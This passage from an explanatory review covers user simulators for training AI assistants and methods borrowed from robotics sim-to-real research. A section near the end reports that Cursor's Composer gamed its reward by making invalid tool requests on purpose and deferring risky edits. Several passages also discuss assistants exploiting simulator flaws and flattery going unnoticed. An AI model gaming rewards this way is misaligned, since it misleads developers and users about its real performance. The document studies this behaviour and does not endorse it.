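They conclude that a larger model helps a fine-tuned simulator but not a role-play simulator, which slightly overstates the contrast. Among the role-play simulators, the assistant trained with the 32B Qwen3 model beat the one trained with the 14B model 53.3% of the time (±2.7 points), so there may be a small benefit. Among the fine-tuned simulators, going from 7B to 14B made no significant difference, and most of the gain came from the step to 32B. Larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted held-out user messages better, so in this case a better fit to human conversations went with better training results.

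### The trial with 283 people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants through Prolific. Each had to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list, such as learning a new language as an adult. They first answered a few questions about the piece, such as who its intended audience was, to clarify what they wanted. In every round, two anonymous assistants replied side by side. The participant picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply for at least five rounds.

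| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with plain role-play did not measurably benefit people, while training with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator was ahead in every round, and its lead tended to grow as the conversation went on.

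In their explanations, participants often described this assistant as personal and attentive to the context, but some found its replies too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They liked the thoroughness of the assistant from role-play but complained that it was stiff and full of bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise, but some participants noticed that it lost track of earlier details.

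This is the strongest evidence that fitting a simulator to human conversations improves transfer, because the design rules out most other explanations, though it leaves several questions unanswered.

The assistants had only 3 billion parameters. A frontier model already handles most writing requests well, so it might gain much less from this practice. It might also be better at finding the simulator's weaknesses. The fine-tuned simulator had its largest advantage on WildBench in writing tasks, so the result probably wouldn't be as good for coding.

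Suh and colleagues didn't test the best role-play simulator, the one with personas, on people. Against plain role-play, the assistant from the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 63.9% on WildBench but 57.3% with people, so its margin over an even split fell by about half. If its margin over role-play with personas shrank in the same proportion, people would prefer it about 54 or 55% of the time, which a trial of this size could barely distinguish from no preference. We therefore know that people prefer the assistant from fine-tuning to the one from plain role-play, but not whether they would prefer it to the one from role-play with personas.

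WildBench also gives the fine-tuned simulator an advantage, because the benchmark's conversations and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat. The conversations are different, but the site and the kind of user are the same. The trial doesn't have this problem, which may be one reason its differences are smaller. Finally, Suh and colleagues trained one assistant per simulator. Their intervals reflect the variation between conversations, but a second training run with the same simulator might have produced a somewhat better or worse assistant.

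### Fitting a simulator to another simulator

Wang and colleagues, who proved the bound on simulator error, also tested fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small assistant, to edit documents and tutor in maths, with either a prompted or a fine-tuned simulator. Editing scores measure the overlap with a target document, and maths scores are the percentage of correct final answers:

| Training | Editing | Maths | Length in editing (thousand tokens) |
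|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 | 2.5 |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0 | 3.1 |
| With a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 | 4.0 |
| With a fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 | 2.3 |

In editing, training with the prompted simulator made the assistant clearly worse and more long-winded. Fine-tuning the simulator removed the damage, but any improvement over training on fixed conversations was within the variation between runs. In maths, the difference between the two simulators was also within that variation.

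The paper describes the simulator as fitted to human behaviour, but its training conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. No people took part in the tests either. The experiment is like fitting one robot simulator to another. It shows that fine-tuning can make a small simulator behave more like a chosen target, and that this can greatly affect the assistant, but it can't show how well the method works when the target is a person.

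People are probably harder to simulate. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, describe spending a month trying to train a user simulator on model-written replies. They ran the same reinforcement learning on 10,000 synthetic replies and on about 10,000 replies from real users, rewarding the simulator for similarity to the reply in the data. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic replies but barely moved on the real ones.

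To find out why, they measured how predictable GPT-4o-mini's replies and real people's replies were to Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on neither. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own, while real people's replies varied much more and were often far less predictable. When a Reddit user asked whether social media and politics were ruining people's lives, models agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons. Real people also mocked the question or pointed out that ignoring politics is a privilege. A simulator can therefore learn quickly from synthetic users because it already writes much as they do, and a developer who looks only at the training curve would mistake this for progress.

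### Aims other than likelihood

Likelihood has a weakness even with real data, since it judges the simulator against the one message the person happened to send. The same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward a simulator for being hard to tell from a particular person. Their method is called Turing-RL. A language model reads some of the person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one, one real and one simulated, and scores from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. A score of 1 means the real message and 7 the simulated one. The reward is

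(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

With the cap, a score of 7 earns no more than a score of 5. In early experiments without it, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge rated as more human than real people's messages.

They started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and compared this reward with one for matching the content of the real message. They then asked 360 people to pick out the real message. The table shows how often people picked the simulated one instead:

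| Simulator | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

In chat, fine-tuning alone fooled people about half the time. The additional training took Turing-RL past the ideal of 50%, so its messages fitted people's idea of a real user better than the real ones did, which the cap was meant to prevent. The test also covers only one message at a time. A simulator could pass it with a plausible follow-up question even if the real person would have been annoyed by the assistant's last answer. Nobody has yet trained an assistant with Turing-RL.

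A judge that reads the whole conversation can catch more. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, used one to simulate users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 real sessions. They then trained a second model, the discriminator, to estimate after each user message how likely the session is to be real. If *p_t* is this probability after message *t*, the message's reward is

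log(*p_t* / (1 − *p_t*)) − log(*p_(t−1)* / (1 − *p_(t−1)*))

A message that raises the probability from 50% to 80% scores log 4, or about 1.4. At the most and least convincing points of each session, the simulator writes eight alternative messages. Training then makes the best more likely than the worst, but only if the best raises the probability and the worst lowers it. The procedure runs three times, each with a new discriminator, so that the simulator can't keep exploiting the weaknesses of an old one.

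DIAL also restored some of the variety in wording that fine-tuning had removed. In real users' sessions, 86% of word pairs were distinct, compared with 78% for a simulator fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions and 73% for one fine-tuned on 160,000. The further training had reinforced common phrases at the expense of rare ones. After three rounds of DIAL, the figure was 84%. Although the likelihood objective in theory favours the full range of human messages, fitting a simulator to more data can make it more repetitive.

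Zhu and colleagues trained their simulator specifically to avoid detection. They report that the discriminator's accuracy fell from near-perfect to near-random, but this is true only at the start of a conversation. For the two versions that were hardest to detect from their first message, its accuracy rose from 53 to 54% on that message to between 87 and 90% by the 25th turn.

Other researchers try to simulate the reasons behind a message. *HumanLM* (2026) scores simulators on six hidden states that the real reply expresses: the person's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and way of communicating. On comments about news, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score from 8.9 to 6.2, and HumanLM's training raised it to 12.7. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently teach a model to sound like a commenter while making it worse at working out what the commenter thinks. This would be a serious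 fault in a simulator used to train an assistant, because the simulator has to react to the assistant's replies, which appear in no log.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) trains one simulator, Ditto, on ten tasks at once, including playing users, students and characters from novels. After each attempt, a judge gives a score and a written critique, such as that the user was too polite. The model tries again using the critique, and GRPO trains it on both attempts so that it gradually stops needing the critique. With 8 billion parameters, Ditto averaged 0.73 across the tasks, compared with 0.68 for training on scores alone and 0.66 for GPT-5.4.

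Some of these tasks have little to do with imitating people. Three test reasoning about what others know and believe, and the simulator earns points for the right answer even when a real user might well get it wrong. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. On a later version of the benchmark with 23 data sets, Ditto scored 53.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 64.1.

### A simulator built for training

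Researchers at Meta and two universities combined several of these ideas in *MIMESIS* (October 2026). They first trained Qwen3.5 models to predict the user's messages in 21.2 million examples from 62 conversation datasets. They then trained the simulator on 2,155 conversations in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these, it learned to write a private thought before each message. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on a range of simulation tasks and 13 patterns of behaviour found in the same conversations.

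The most common pattern was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Other patterns included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress and refusing to answer its questions. In the customer-service scenarios used to practise these patterns, the reward depended mostly on whether the behaviour occurred and whether its timing was suitable. The researchers took the patterns from real conversations but did not match how often they occurred there. Two thirds of the scenarios called for one of the 13 patterns. This part of the method is therefore closer to randomization than to system identification.

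The paper also shows how much the choice of simulator affects test results. On τ-bench, a fixed assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. With three frontier models as simulated customers, its success rate was between 82.4% and 84.4%. With two small Qwen models that hadn't been trained as simulators, the rate was about 15 points lower than with people. With every purpose-built simulator, it was within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

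The size of this gap is somewhat uncertain. The paper names GPT-5.5 as the assistant, but its success rate with people, 63.6%, is exactly what Zhou and colleagues had measured using GPT-5.2. If the human figure comes from their study, some of the 20-point difference reflects a better assistant rather than easier customers. Zhou and colleagues used the same assistant throughout and found a gap of at most 14 points.

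The researchers then froze the simulator and trained assistants with it in conversations across a range of tasks. They tested the assistants with nine simulators that had not been used in training. The assistant trained with MIMESIS scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for the one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and it scored higher with all nine simulators.

Another method, coached self-distillation, raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and writes a short note on how the assistant could have replied better. A copy of the assistant that has the note then rates each word of the original reply. Training reinforces the words that the note makes more likely, and the finished assistant works without notes.

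These gains are consistent, but all nine test users were language models, and some had been trained on the same kinds of data as MIMESIS. This overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the gains were larger with several frontier models. Whether people would notice any improvement is untested.

### When fidelity scores and training value disagree

The evidence on fine-tuned simulators appears contradictory. UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat, scores only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. Anyone choosing a training partner by this index would pick GPT-4o. Yet Suh and colleagues used much the same method and got a simulator that was clearly more useful for training than role-play was.

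The components of the index suggest a better explanation than the differences between the two simulators. More than half of the gap between UserLM-8B and GPT-4o comes from the information dimension, which partly reflects how many order numbers and similar details customers give. The simulator from Suh and colleagues is larger and builds on a different model, and nobody has measured its score on the index.

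UserLM-8B gave away far too many such details when its script was full of them. When a simulator of this kind has only a one-line goal, as in the experiment by Suh and colleagues, it tends to hold information back and leave requests ambiguous. A fidelity score measured with detailed scripts is therefore little guide to how useful the same recipe will be with one-line goals.

MIMESIS also starts with human messages, and it outscores the frontier models on a version of the same index, so the low score does not reflect a general drawback of training on such messages.

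A deeper reason for disagreement is that training depends on comparing replies, whereas most fidelity scores measure how closely the simulator matches people on average. For training, the simulator has to respond more favourably to the replies that would serve people better.

The results from *DIAL* show that the two kinds of accuracy can come apart. GPT-5 looked for problems in the chatbot's messages, such as dismissing what the user feels. With real users, 3.02% of messages had one. With the simulators that had only been fine-tuned, the figure was between 3.07% and 3.31%, an almost perfect match. Zhu and colleagues then compared 14 versions of the chatbot, to see whether those with more problems in simulation also had more with real people:

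| Simulator | Correlation with real problem rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fine-tuned on 160,000 sessions | 0.53 |
| After one round of DIAL | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.78 |

Fine-tuning corrected the average but didn't make the simulator better at telling good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation improved only with the additional training. These figures are imprecise because they come from 14 chatbots, and the 95% interval for the 0.82 correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. This test is more relevant for a training partner than resemblance alone, because it measures whether the simulator and real people would favour the same assistant. It doesn't cover assistants that have learned to exploit the simulator, since none of the 14 had trained with it.

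## The residual gap and correcting it with real people

Randomizing a simulator or fitting it to data can only correct what the simulator can represent. The mismatch that remains is the residual gap. For example, if a robot simulator has no setting for a flexible joint, no combination of mass and friction will reproduce one.

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of gap between two physics simulators, one of which stood in for reality. They recorded a humanoid robot's movements in that simulator and replayed the same commands in the other. For one-second movements, the average position error was 80.8 mm. Fitting the second simulator's mass, balance and motor settings reduced the error only to 77.6 mm, while a learned correction reduced it to 37.9 mm.

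A user simulator built on a language model can represent almost any reaction, but it receives only the user's goal and the conversation so far. A real person may also remember that the assistant invented a reference last week, or check the assistant's answer on another website before replying.

People can also see their role differently. In *UserRL* (2025), five computer science students replaced the simulated user in two games where the user knows the answer and judges the assistant's attempts. They were told not to give anything away but sometimes gave subtle hints, and the assistants tended to do better with them than with the simulator. The residual gap can therefore help an assistant, although five students are too few to show how common this is.

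### Correcting the simulated reaction

One remedy from robotics is to train a second model to predict how the real outcome will differ from the simulated one, and add this difference to the simulator's prediction. For people, the simulator would reply to the same history as the person at each point in a real conversation, and the second model would learn how the person's reply differed from the simulator's.

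Messages can't be subtracted from one another, but a correction model can change how often each reaction occurs. Suppose an assistant proposes a flawed edit to a document:

| Reaction | Simulator | People | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the edit | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Asks a question | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Rejects the edit | 5% | 50% | 10 |

Multiplying the simulator's probabilities by these weights gives the human probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of real and simulated reactions can estimate the weights. If it gives a reaction a probability *D* of being real, the estimated weight is *D* / (1 − *D*). But if the simulator never rejects an edit, reweighting its reactions cannot produce a rejection.

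This exact method is still only a proposal for user simulators. The closest thing researchers have tried is training the simulator itself against a classifier, as in DIAL, which simulated the users of a mental health chatbot. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that training the classifier only once made simulated users easier to tell from real ones, because the simulator learned to meet a flawed standard of naturalness. The paper's classifier also receives the user's messages and goal but none of the assistant's replies, so it can't detect when a simulated user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer, which is the kind of error that matters most in training.

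### Changing the action instead

Roboticists can also leave the simulator alone and change the commands it receives. Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, do this in five steps:

1. They run the current controller on the real robot and in the simulator, and record both.
2. From the real recordings, they train a forward model *f*, which predicts how a command will move the real robot.
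3. From the simulated recordings, they train an inverse model, which finds the command that produces a given movement in the simulator.
4. Whenever the controller issues a command *a* in state *s*, a program replaces it with *g*(*s*, *a*) = inverse model(*s*, *f*(*s*, *a*)).
5. They train the controller in this altered simulator and test it on the robot. If it has improved, they can repeat the process with new recordings.

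For example, a simulated shoulder may jump to a new angle while the real one moves slowly. The program then passes on a smaller command, so the simulated arm moves slowly too. With this method, Hanna and colleagues made a humanoid robot walk 43% faster than with a state-of-the-art hand-coded walk.

Gao and colleagues replace the two models with one. They start the simulator in a recorded state and let the model adjust the recorded command. They reward the model for bringing the simulated robot close to the recorded next state and penalise it for large adjustments. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the model learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. The controller then trains with these adjustments in place and runs on the real robot without them.

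This worked better than correcting the predicted state. The table shows the position error in millimetres from the test with two simulators:

| Method | 0.25 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19.5 | 33.3 | 80.8 |
| Fitted settings | 19.4 | 32.1 | 77.6 |
| Corrected state | 24.4 | 36.5 | 68.1 |
| Corrected commands | 19.9 | 26.8 | 37.9 |

On the real robot, training with the corrected commands reduced the error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick. For a basketball player's celebration that the correction model had not trained on, the error fell from 159 to 112 mm. These are only two movements, and the real-world test didn't include a controller trained with fitted settings. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recordings, and two robots broke during data collection, so the researchers corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

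For an assistant, grounded action transformation would mean changing its reply before the simulated user reads it. For example, a program could delete the parts of a long reply that people tend to skim, so that training rewards putting a warning first. Liu and colleagues recommend it for agents built on language models in their paper on the sim-to-real gap, but they have not tested it on people.

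People's unpredictability would be an obstacle. Hanna and colleagues found that their original method can fail when the same command has varying results. Their robot learned to walk stably on a rough surface only with a version that also models this randomness. If half of people welcome a suggestion and half resent it, a forward model that predicts one average reaction will match neither group. A simulated user that approves of everything would be another obstacle, because no change to the assistant's reply will produce an objection.

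### A short stage of learning from real users

A robot can also learn a small policy in the real world whose corrections are added to the actions of the policy trained in simulation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the idea of adding a learned correction to a fixed controller back to 1988. Some versions start with a correction of zero, so the robot initially behaves as before, and some limit how large the correction can get.

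*SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ten tasks in which a robot fits two parts together. The original policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation but much less often in reality. The researchers collected 20 successful attempts per task and trained a corrective policy on the robot for half an hour. Success rose to between 95% and 100%, an average relative improvement of 38.4%. A policy trained on the robot with the same 20 attempts and half hour, but without the original policy's help, did poorly.

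The corrective policy also used camera images, which the original policy did not receive. It could therefore detect details missing from the simulation, such as which way round a USB plug fits. A corrective stage for an assistant might similarly use signals that simulated users don't provide, such as how long a person takes to reply.

However, the robot chose 15 actions per second, or up to 27,000 in half an hour, while a person might send 20 messages in that time. Learning from real users therefore takes either many people or a way to learn more from each message.

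*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the programming software company Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on real users' reactions, because the user is much harder to simulate than the computer the assistant works on. Each update uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, including tests for new faults. In a comparison on live users, this training made the assistant's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Learning from real users can therefore work on a large scale, although these updates change the whole model instead of adding a small correction.

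*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from each message. The paper reports that in 26.5% of users' messages in WildChat, the user tried an earlier request again and gave feedback, such as asking for more detail. A language model uses this feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory reply, and the assistant is trained to prefer the rewrite. The resulting assistant was better at following instructions and suiting individual users, and a study with human raters supported these results.

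Jin and colleagues replaced the original ChatGPT replies with ones from a Llama model, which weakens their method because some of the complaints may not apply to the new replies. They also trained on a fixed log, and only propose a continuous loop in which the assistant learns from people's reactions to its own replies.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a copilot trained to correct the movements of a simulated person steering a robot. The researchers built this simple simulated operator from less than five minutes of recordings of real people, and it imitates what they did in similar situations. Steering a robot towards a socket is a much narrower task than conversation, so five minutes of chat would be far too little to build a simulated conversation partner.

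### Adapting during a conversation

An assistant can also adapt to a person without further training, by treating their earlier messages as evidence. Suppose 20% of users are impatient, and that impatient users answer a question curtly 80% of the time, while others do so 20% of the time. After one curt answer, the probability that the user is impatient rises to 50%. If the two answers are independent given the kind of user, a second curt answer raises it to 80%. An assistant could reasonably stop asking questions at that point.

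Training in simulation can teach this only if the signals mean the same thing there as with real people. If patient and impatient simulated users are equally curt, curtness leaves the probability at 20%, and the assistant learns to ignore it.

Some adaptation between conversations already exists. Jin and colleagues' assistant receives a summary of the user's preferences, which a language model updates from the conversation history. As a future direction, Microsoft proposes going further, with agents that reflect on why a conversation went wrong and remember the lesson for next time.

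### Simulators that go out of date

A correction is valid only for behaviour like that in the recordings. Hanna and colleagues therefore advise correcting the simulator again after each round of training, because a new walk puts the robot in situations the old one never reached.

User simulators have the same problem. The WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues used for fine-tuning all involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. If those chatbots rarely pointed out flaws in users' plans, the simulator has little data on how users respond when a new assistant does. Training the assistant makes this worse, since every update can move its behaviour further from that of the chatbots in the logs.

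One remedy is to simulate only a short part of each conversation. The program copies a real conversation up to some point, lets the new assistant take over, and simulates one or two rounds. Simulating two rounds instead of five lowers Wang and colleagues' bound on the gap by 60%, if only the finished conversation is scored and the simulator's error per turn stays the same. But the assistant then trains mainly in situations that an older assistant created, and it isn't rewarded for benefits that appear after the simulated rounds.

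Researchers have tried simple versions of this with user simulators. Suh and colleagues started a role-play simulator from real people's opening messages, which produced a better assistant than plain role-play did, but the simulator still wrote every later message. Zhang and colleagues taught assistants to ask clarifying questions and simulated only one further exchange.

Another remedy is to penalize the assistant where the simulator is unreliable. A developer can train several simulators and use

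reward in training = simulated score − λ × disagreement between the simulators

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one reply scores 8 on average with a disagreement of 3, and another scores 7 with a disagreement of 0.5. If λ is 1, the second wins by 6.5 to 5. This makes it harder to exploit one simulator's mistake, but it doesn't help if all the simulators make the same mistake, and Mehri and colleagues found that many do. It can also discourage an assistant from doing anything new, including useful things such as asking questions that older chatbots didn't ask.

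Developers can instead repeatedly give the latest assistant to a small group of users, refit the simulator with the new conversations added to its data, and continue training. This addresses the problem directly, but every round needs new people, and ordinary conversations may rarely reveal the simulator's worst errors.

### Looking for the errors that matter

Policy-aware simulator learning, which Dann and colleagues proposed in May 2026, chooses the new data more deliberately. The aim is to find

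the simulator that minimizes max over policies of |score in reality − score in simulation|

This is a minimax problem in which one player looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulation and reality, and the other changes the simulator to shrink that gap.

Testing every policy is impossible, so Dann and colleagues train a critic to detect where simulated outcomes differ from real ones. They reward a second policy for reaching those situations in the real environment, train the simulator on the data this policy collects, and repeat the process. In one demonstration, an agent has to pass through a gap in a wall where a strong wind blows. Random movement rarely leads there, so the first simulator predicts the wind badly. The critic detects the error, and the next rounds collect more data near the gap.

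The method can lower average accuracy to improve accuracy in the situations where errors matter most. In a pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the most sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. Dann and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in simulators built with their method came close to the best possible performance in all four control tasks, while those trained in simulators fitted in the usual way to data from a reward-seeking policy failed in three.

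The "real" environment in these tests was a physics simulator, and each run used a million steps in it. At a minute per message, a million messages from people would take about 16,700 hours. Dann and colleagues leave language models to future work.

A less demanding version might be practical for assistants. Dann and colleagues point out that repeated rounds of training on human feedback already work similarly, because the latest policy tends to expose flaws in the reward model, which people then correct. A developer could do the same with a newly trained assistant by having volunteers talk to it and concentrating on conversations where the simulator had predicted a much better reaction than the volunteers gave. This would catch cases where the simulator overrated the assistant's behaviour, but would miss useful behaviour that the simulator had wrongly discouraged.

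### What short conversations cannot show

Even a simulator that predicts every reaction within a conversation can miss how people change over months. Suppose an assistant gives wrong answers 5% of the time and a new user checks half of its answers. The user then accepts a wrong answer 2.5% of the time. If months of mostly good answers lead the user to check only one in ten, this rises to 4.5%, although the assistant hasn't changed. A simulator fitted to new users would miss almost half of the harm.

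Dependence creates a similar problem. An assistant that writes someone's letters may get a higher score in each conversation than one that helps them write their own. After twenty letters, the person who was helped to write may no longer need help, but a reward given at the end of each conversation doesn't measure this. The trial by Suh and colleagues couldn't detect such effects either, because each participant had only one session.

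Logs that identify returning users could help. Jin and colleagues grouped WildChat's conversations by user and found that some people's needs changed over time. But a person who loses trust in an assistant may stop using it, so the log would contain mostly people who were satisfied enough to return. It would also be hard to tell whether the assistant had caused a user to change. Randomly assigning people to different assistants for several months could separate the assistant's effect from other causes.

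People also behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI. WildChat's users knew this, so a simulator fitted to their messages reflects how people treated chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and those habits may not last. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Some might also exaggerate their complaints to get better service, which would make complaints a less reliable reward.

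### Limits on learning from real people

A developer can limit the harm that bad replies do to real people during an experiment by restricting how far the assistant may depart from its tested behaviour and by excluding people in distress. But excluding them means that the assistant learns least about the people with whom mistakes are most serious. Deliberately searching for a simulator's errors would be harder to justify, because the assistant might have to provoke or mislead people to find them.

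An assistant trained with real users can still exploit its reward. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a software tool. Composer learned to make such requests on purpose to avoid a negative reward when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

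Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code, which people can run, but less convincing for flattery or bad personal advice, because the person may be pleased with the reply and never discover the harm.

Consent and privacy also limit the data. Conversations about an illness or a divorce may be just the data that would make a simulator more realistic, but people who agree to use a chatbot haven't necessarily agreed to help train an imitation of its users. Those who do volunteer may differ from those who refuse, so the correction could work well for volunteers but badly for everyone else.

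## Which social behaviours have been tested on people after simulated training

Systems trained with simulators have been tested on people for cooperation, help with writing, persuasion and a few other behaviours. For teaching and emotional support, the studies below used language models in place of people. Researchers were already testing simulator-trained systems on people well before language models could play the user. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) reported ratings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, who talked to dialogue systems trained with different simulators.

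### Cooperating in a game

The longest series of human tests uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, which earns the team 20 points. They can't talk, so each has to use the other's movements to predict what they will do next.

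Game-playing programs usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play had produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but Carroll and colleagues argued that it works there because the games are competitive, so an opponent's mistakes help the program. In their example, a program that plans for a perfect opponent chooses a move worth 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. When the other player is a partner, a program that plans for perfect play chooses a move worth 8 points but gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake. Programs that train together can also develop private conventions. In the card game Hanabi, they learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would guess.

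Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. A new agent started with self-play and gradually switched to practising with this model. In most kitchens, it scored higher with real players than agents trained by self-play or in a changing population of other agents, and in some kitchens the difference was statistically significant. Its advantage was smaller with real players than with a second model that imitated human players.

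The human model was crude. It sometimes kept walking into its partner, so the researchers made it take a random action when it got stuck. It also predicted real players' moves much less accurately than the moves of the imitation player used for testing, but practising with it still made the agent a better partner. However, a planning program that relied on the model's predictions could do very badly when its partner didn't behave as predicted.

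Later researchers tried to do without human recordings. Fictitious Co-Play, a method from 2021, trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points and saves copies of each one early, midway and late in training. The final agent practises with all of these copies, so its partners range from beginners to experts. This is domain randomization applied to partners, and it requires no human players. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator that runs about 30,000 game steps in one second, which is more than all the human play that Carroll and colleagues recorded for one kitchen.

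*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated players to generate many kinds of partner, then uses a small amount of human data to make the generated partners more human-like.

Human tests have become common in this field. *CooT* (2025) had 36 people play with four agents and rank them, and *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) recruited 40 people for six rounds each. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also tested people, hiding which method had produced each agent and varying the order between participants. These tests are hard to replace with imitations of people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitations with the recorded players and found that the imitations didn't cover all the ways people divided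 up the cooking and serving.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Their agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. Seventy-three people played a short game with each of six agents, in random order. Zhang's agent had never trained in the two test kitchens, while four of the other five had. It still scored significantly higher than all five, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

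This is good evidence that varied practice can transfer to people, but it may not show that the agent learned much about people. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents mostly fail with new partners in Overcooked because the partners lead them into situations they never met in training. An agent that has practised in thousands of kitchens meets fewer unfamiliar situations, whoever its partner is. Gessler and colleagues therefore consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination and propose a version in which partners must agree on signals as they play.

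Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that practising with varied partners helps beyond the benefit of varied settings. In a second game, two players had to go to the same goal, out of two. With unfamiliar partners and goal locations, an agent that had practised in many settings, but only with itself, scored about half as much as one that had also practised with varied partners. However, all the partners in this game were programs.

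### Working on a document and asking questions

The best-known test of collaboration is that of Wu and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B to consider how a conversation would continue after each reply. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to imitate the style of the user's earlier messages. For each possible reply, the program simulated the next few rounds and calculated

reward = task score + interactivity − min(λ × length, 1)

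The task score measured how close the finished document was to a target article, whether code passed its tests, or whether the answer to a maths problem was correct. A language model rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The last term penalized long conversations, and λ (lambda) set the strength of the penalty.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the trained assistant, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. The conversations had at least eight rounds and took 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

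| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who rated the document very good | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Participants who found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The paper reports a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This seems to mean 17.6 percentage points, not a 17.6% higher average rating, because it equals the difference between the two figures in the first row. If each assistant had about 67 participants, the standard error of that difference is about 8.5 points, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

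People finished 10.4% faster with the trained assistant than with the original, and 15.6% faster than with the original when it was instructed to ask questions. That instruction therefore made people about 6% slower, and one participant complained that the instructed assistant kept asking the same things. Ratings of the original assistant fell between the sixth and ninth rounds, while ratings of the other two rose. Another participant said the original had "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained assistant also had faults, such as asking for information the person had already given.

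The habit of asking also carried over to a new task, though at a cost. Wu and colleagues took an assistant they had trained only on coding and gave it questions about a text, some of which were ambiguous:

| | Original | Trained on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions | 16.3% | 52.8% |
| Answered clear questions directly | 90.4% | 72.3% |

The trained assistant asked clarifying questions more often when they were needed, but it also asked some that weren't. At these rates, it makes the right choice more often than the original only if at least a third of the questions it receives are ambiguous. No people took part in this test, so it can't show how annoying they would find the unnecessary questions.

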